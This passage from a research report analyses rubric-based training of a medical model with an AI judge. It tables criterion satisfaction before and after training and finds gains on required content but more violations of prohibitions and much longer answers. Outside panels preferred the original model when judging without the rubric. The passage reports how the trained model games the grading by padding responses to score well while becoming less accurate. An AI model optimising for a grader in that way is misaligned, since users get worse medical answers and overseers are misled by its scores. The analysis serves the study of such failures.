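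In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared how often responses satisfied different criteria before and after training. This is the closest evidence to a breakdown by criterion type.

| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, disclaimers and style that should be present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
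| Freedom from factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Things the response must not do | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The model improved most on what it should include and got worse on what it should avoid. Poor grading of prohibitions could explain this, because it would weaken the incentive to obey them. But prohibitions carried only 5.0% of the weight, so the incentive would be weak even with a perfect judge. Responses also nearly tripled in length, which gave the model more chances to violate a prohibition. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the judge's error rate for each type, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

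Accurate verdicts would not have fixed the rubric's imbalance. When the three panel models used the rubric to compare responses, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less accurate and much less concise.
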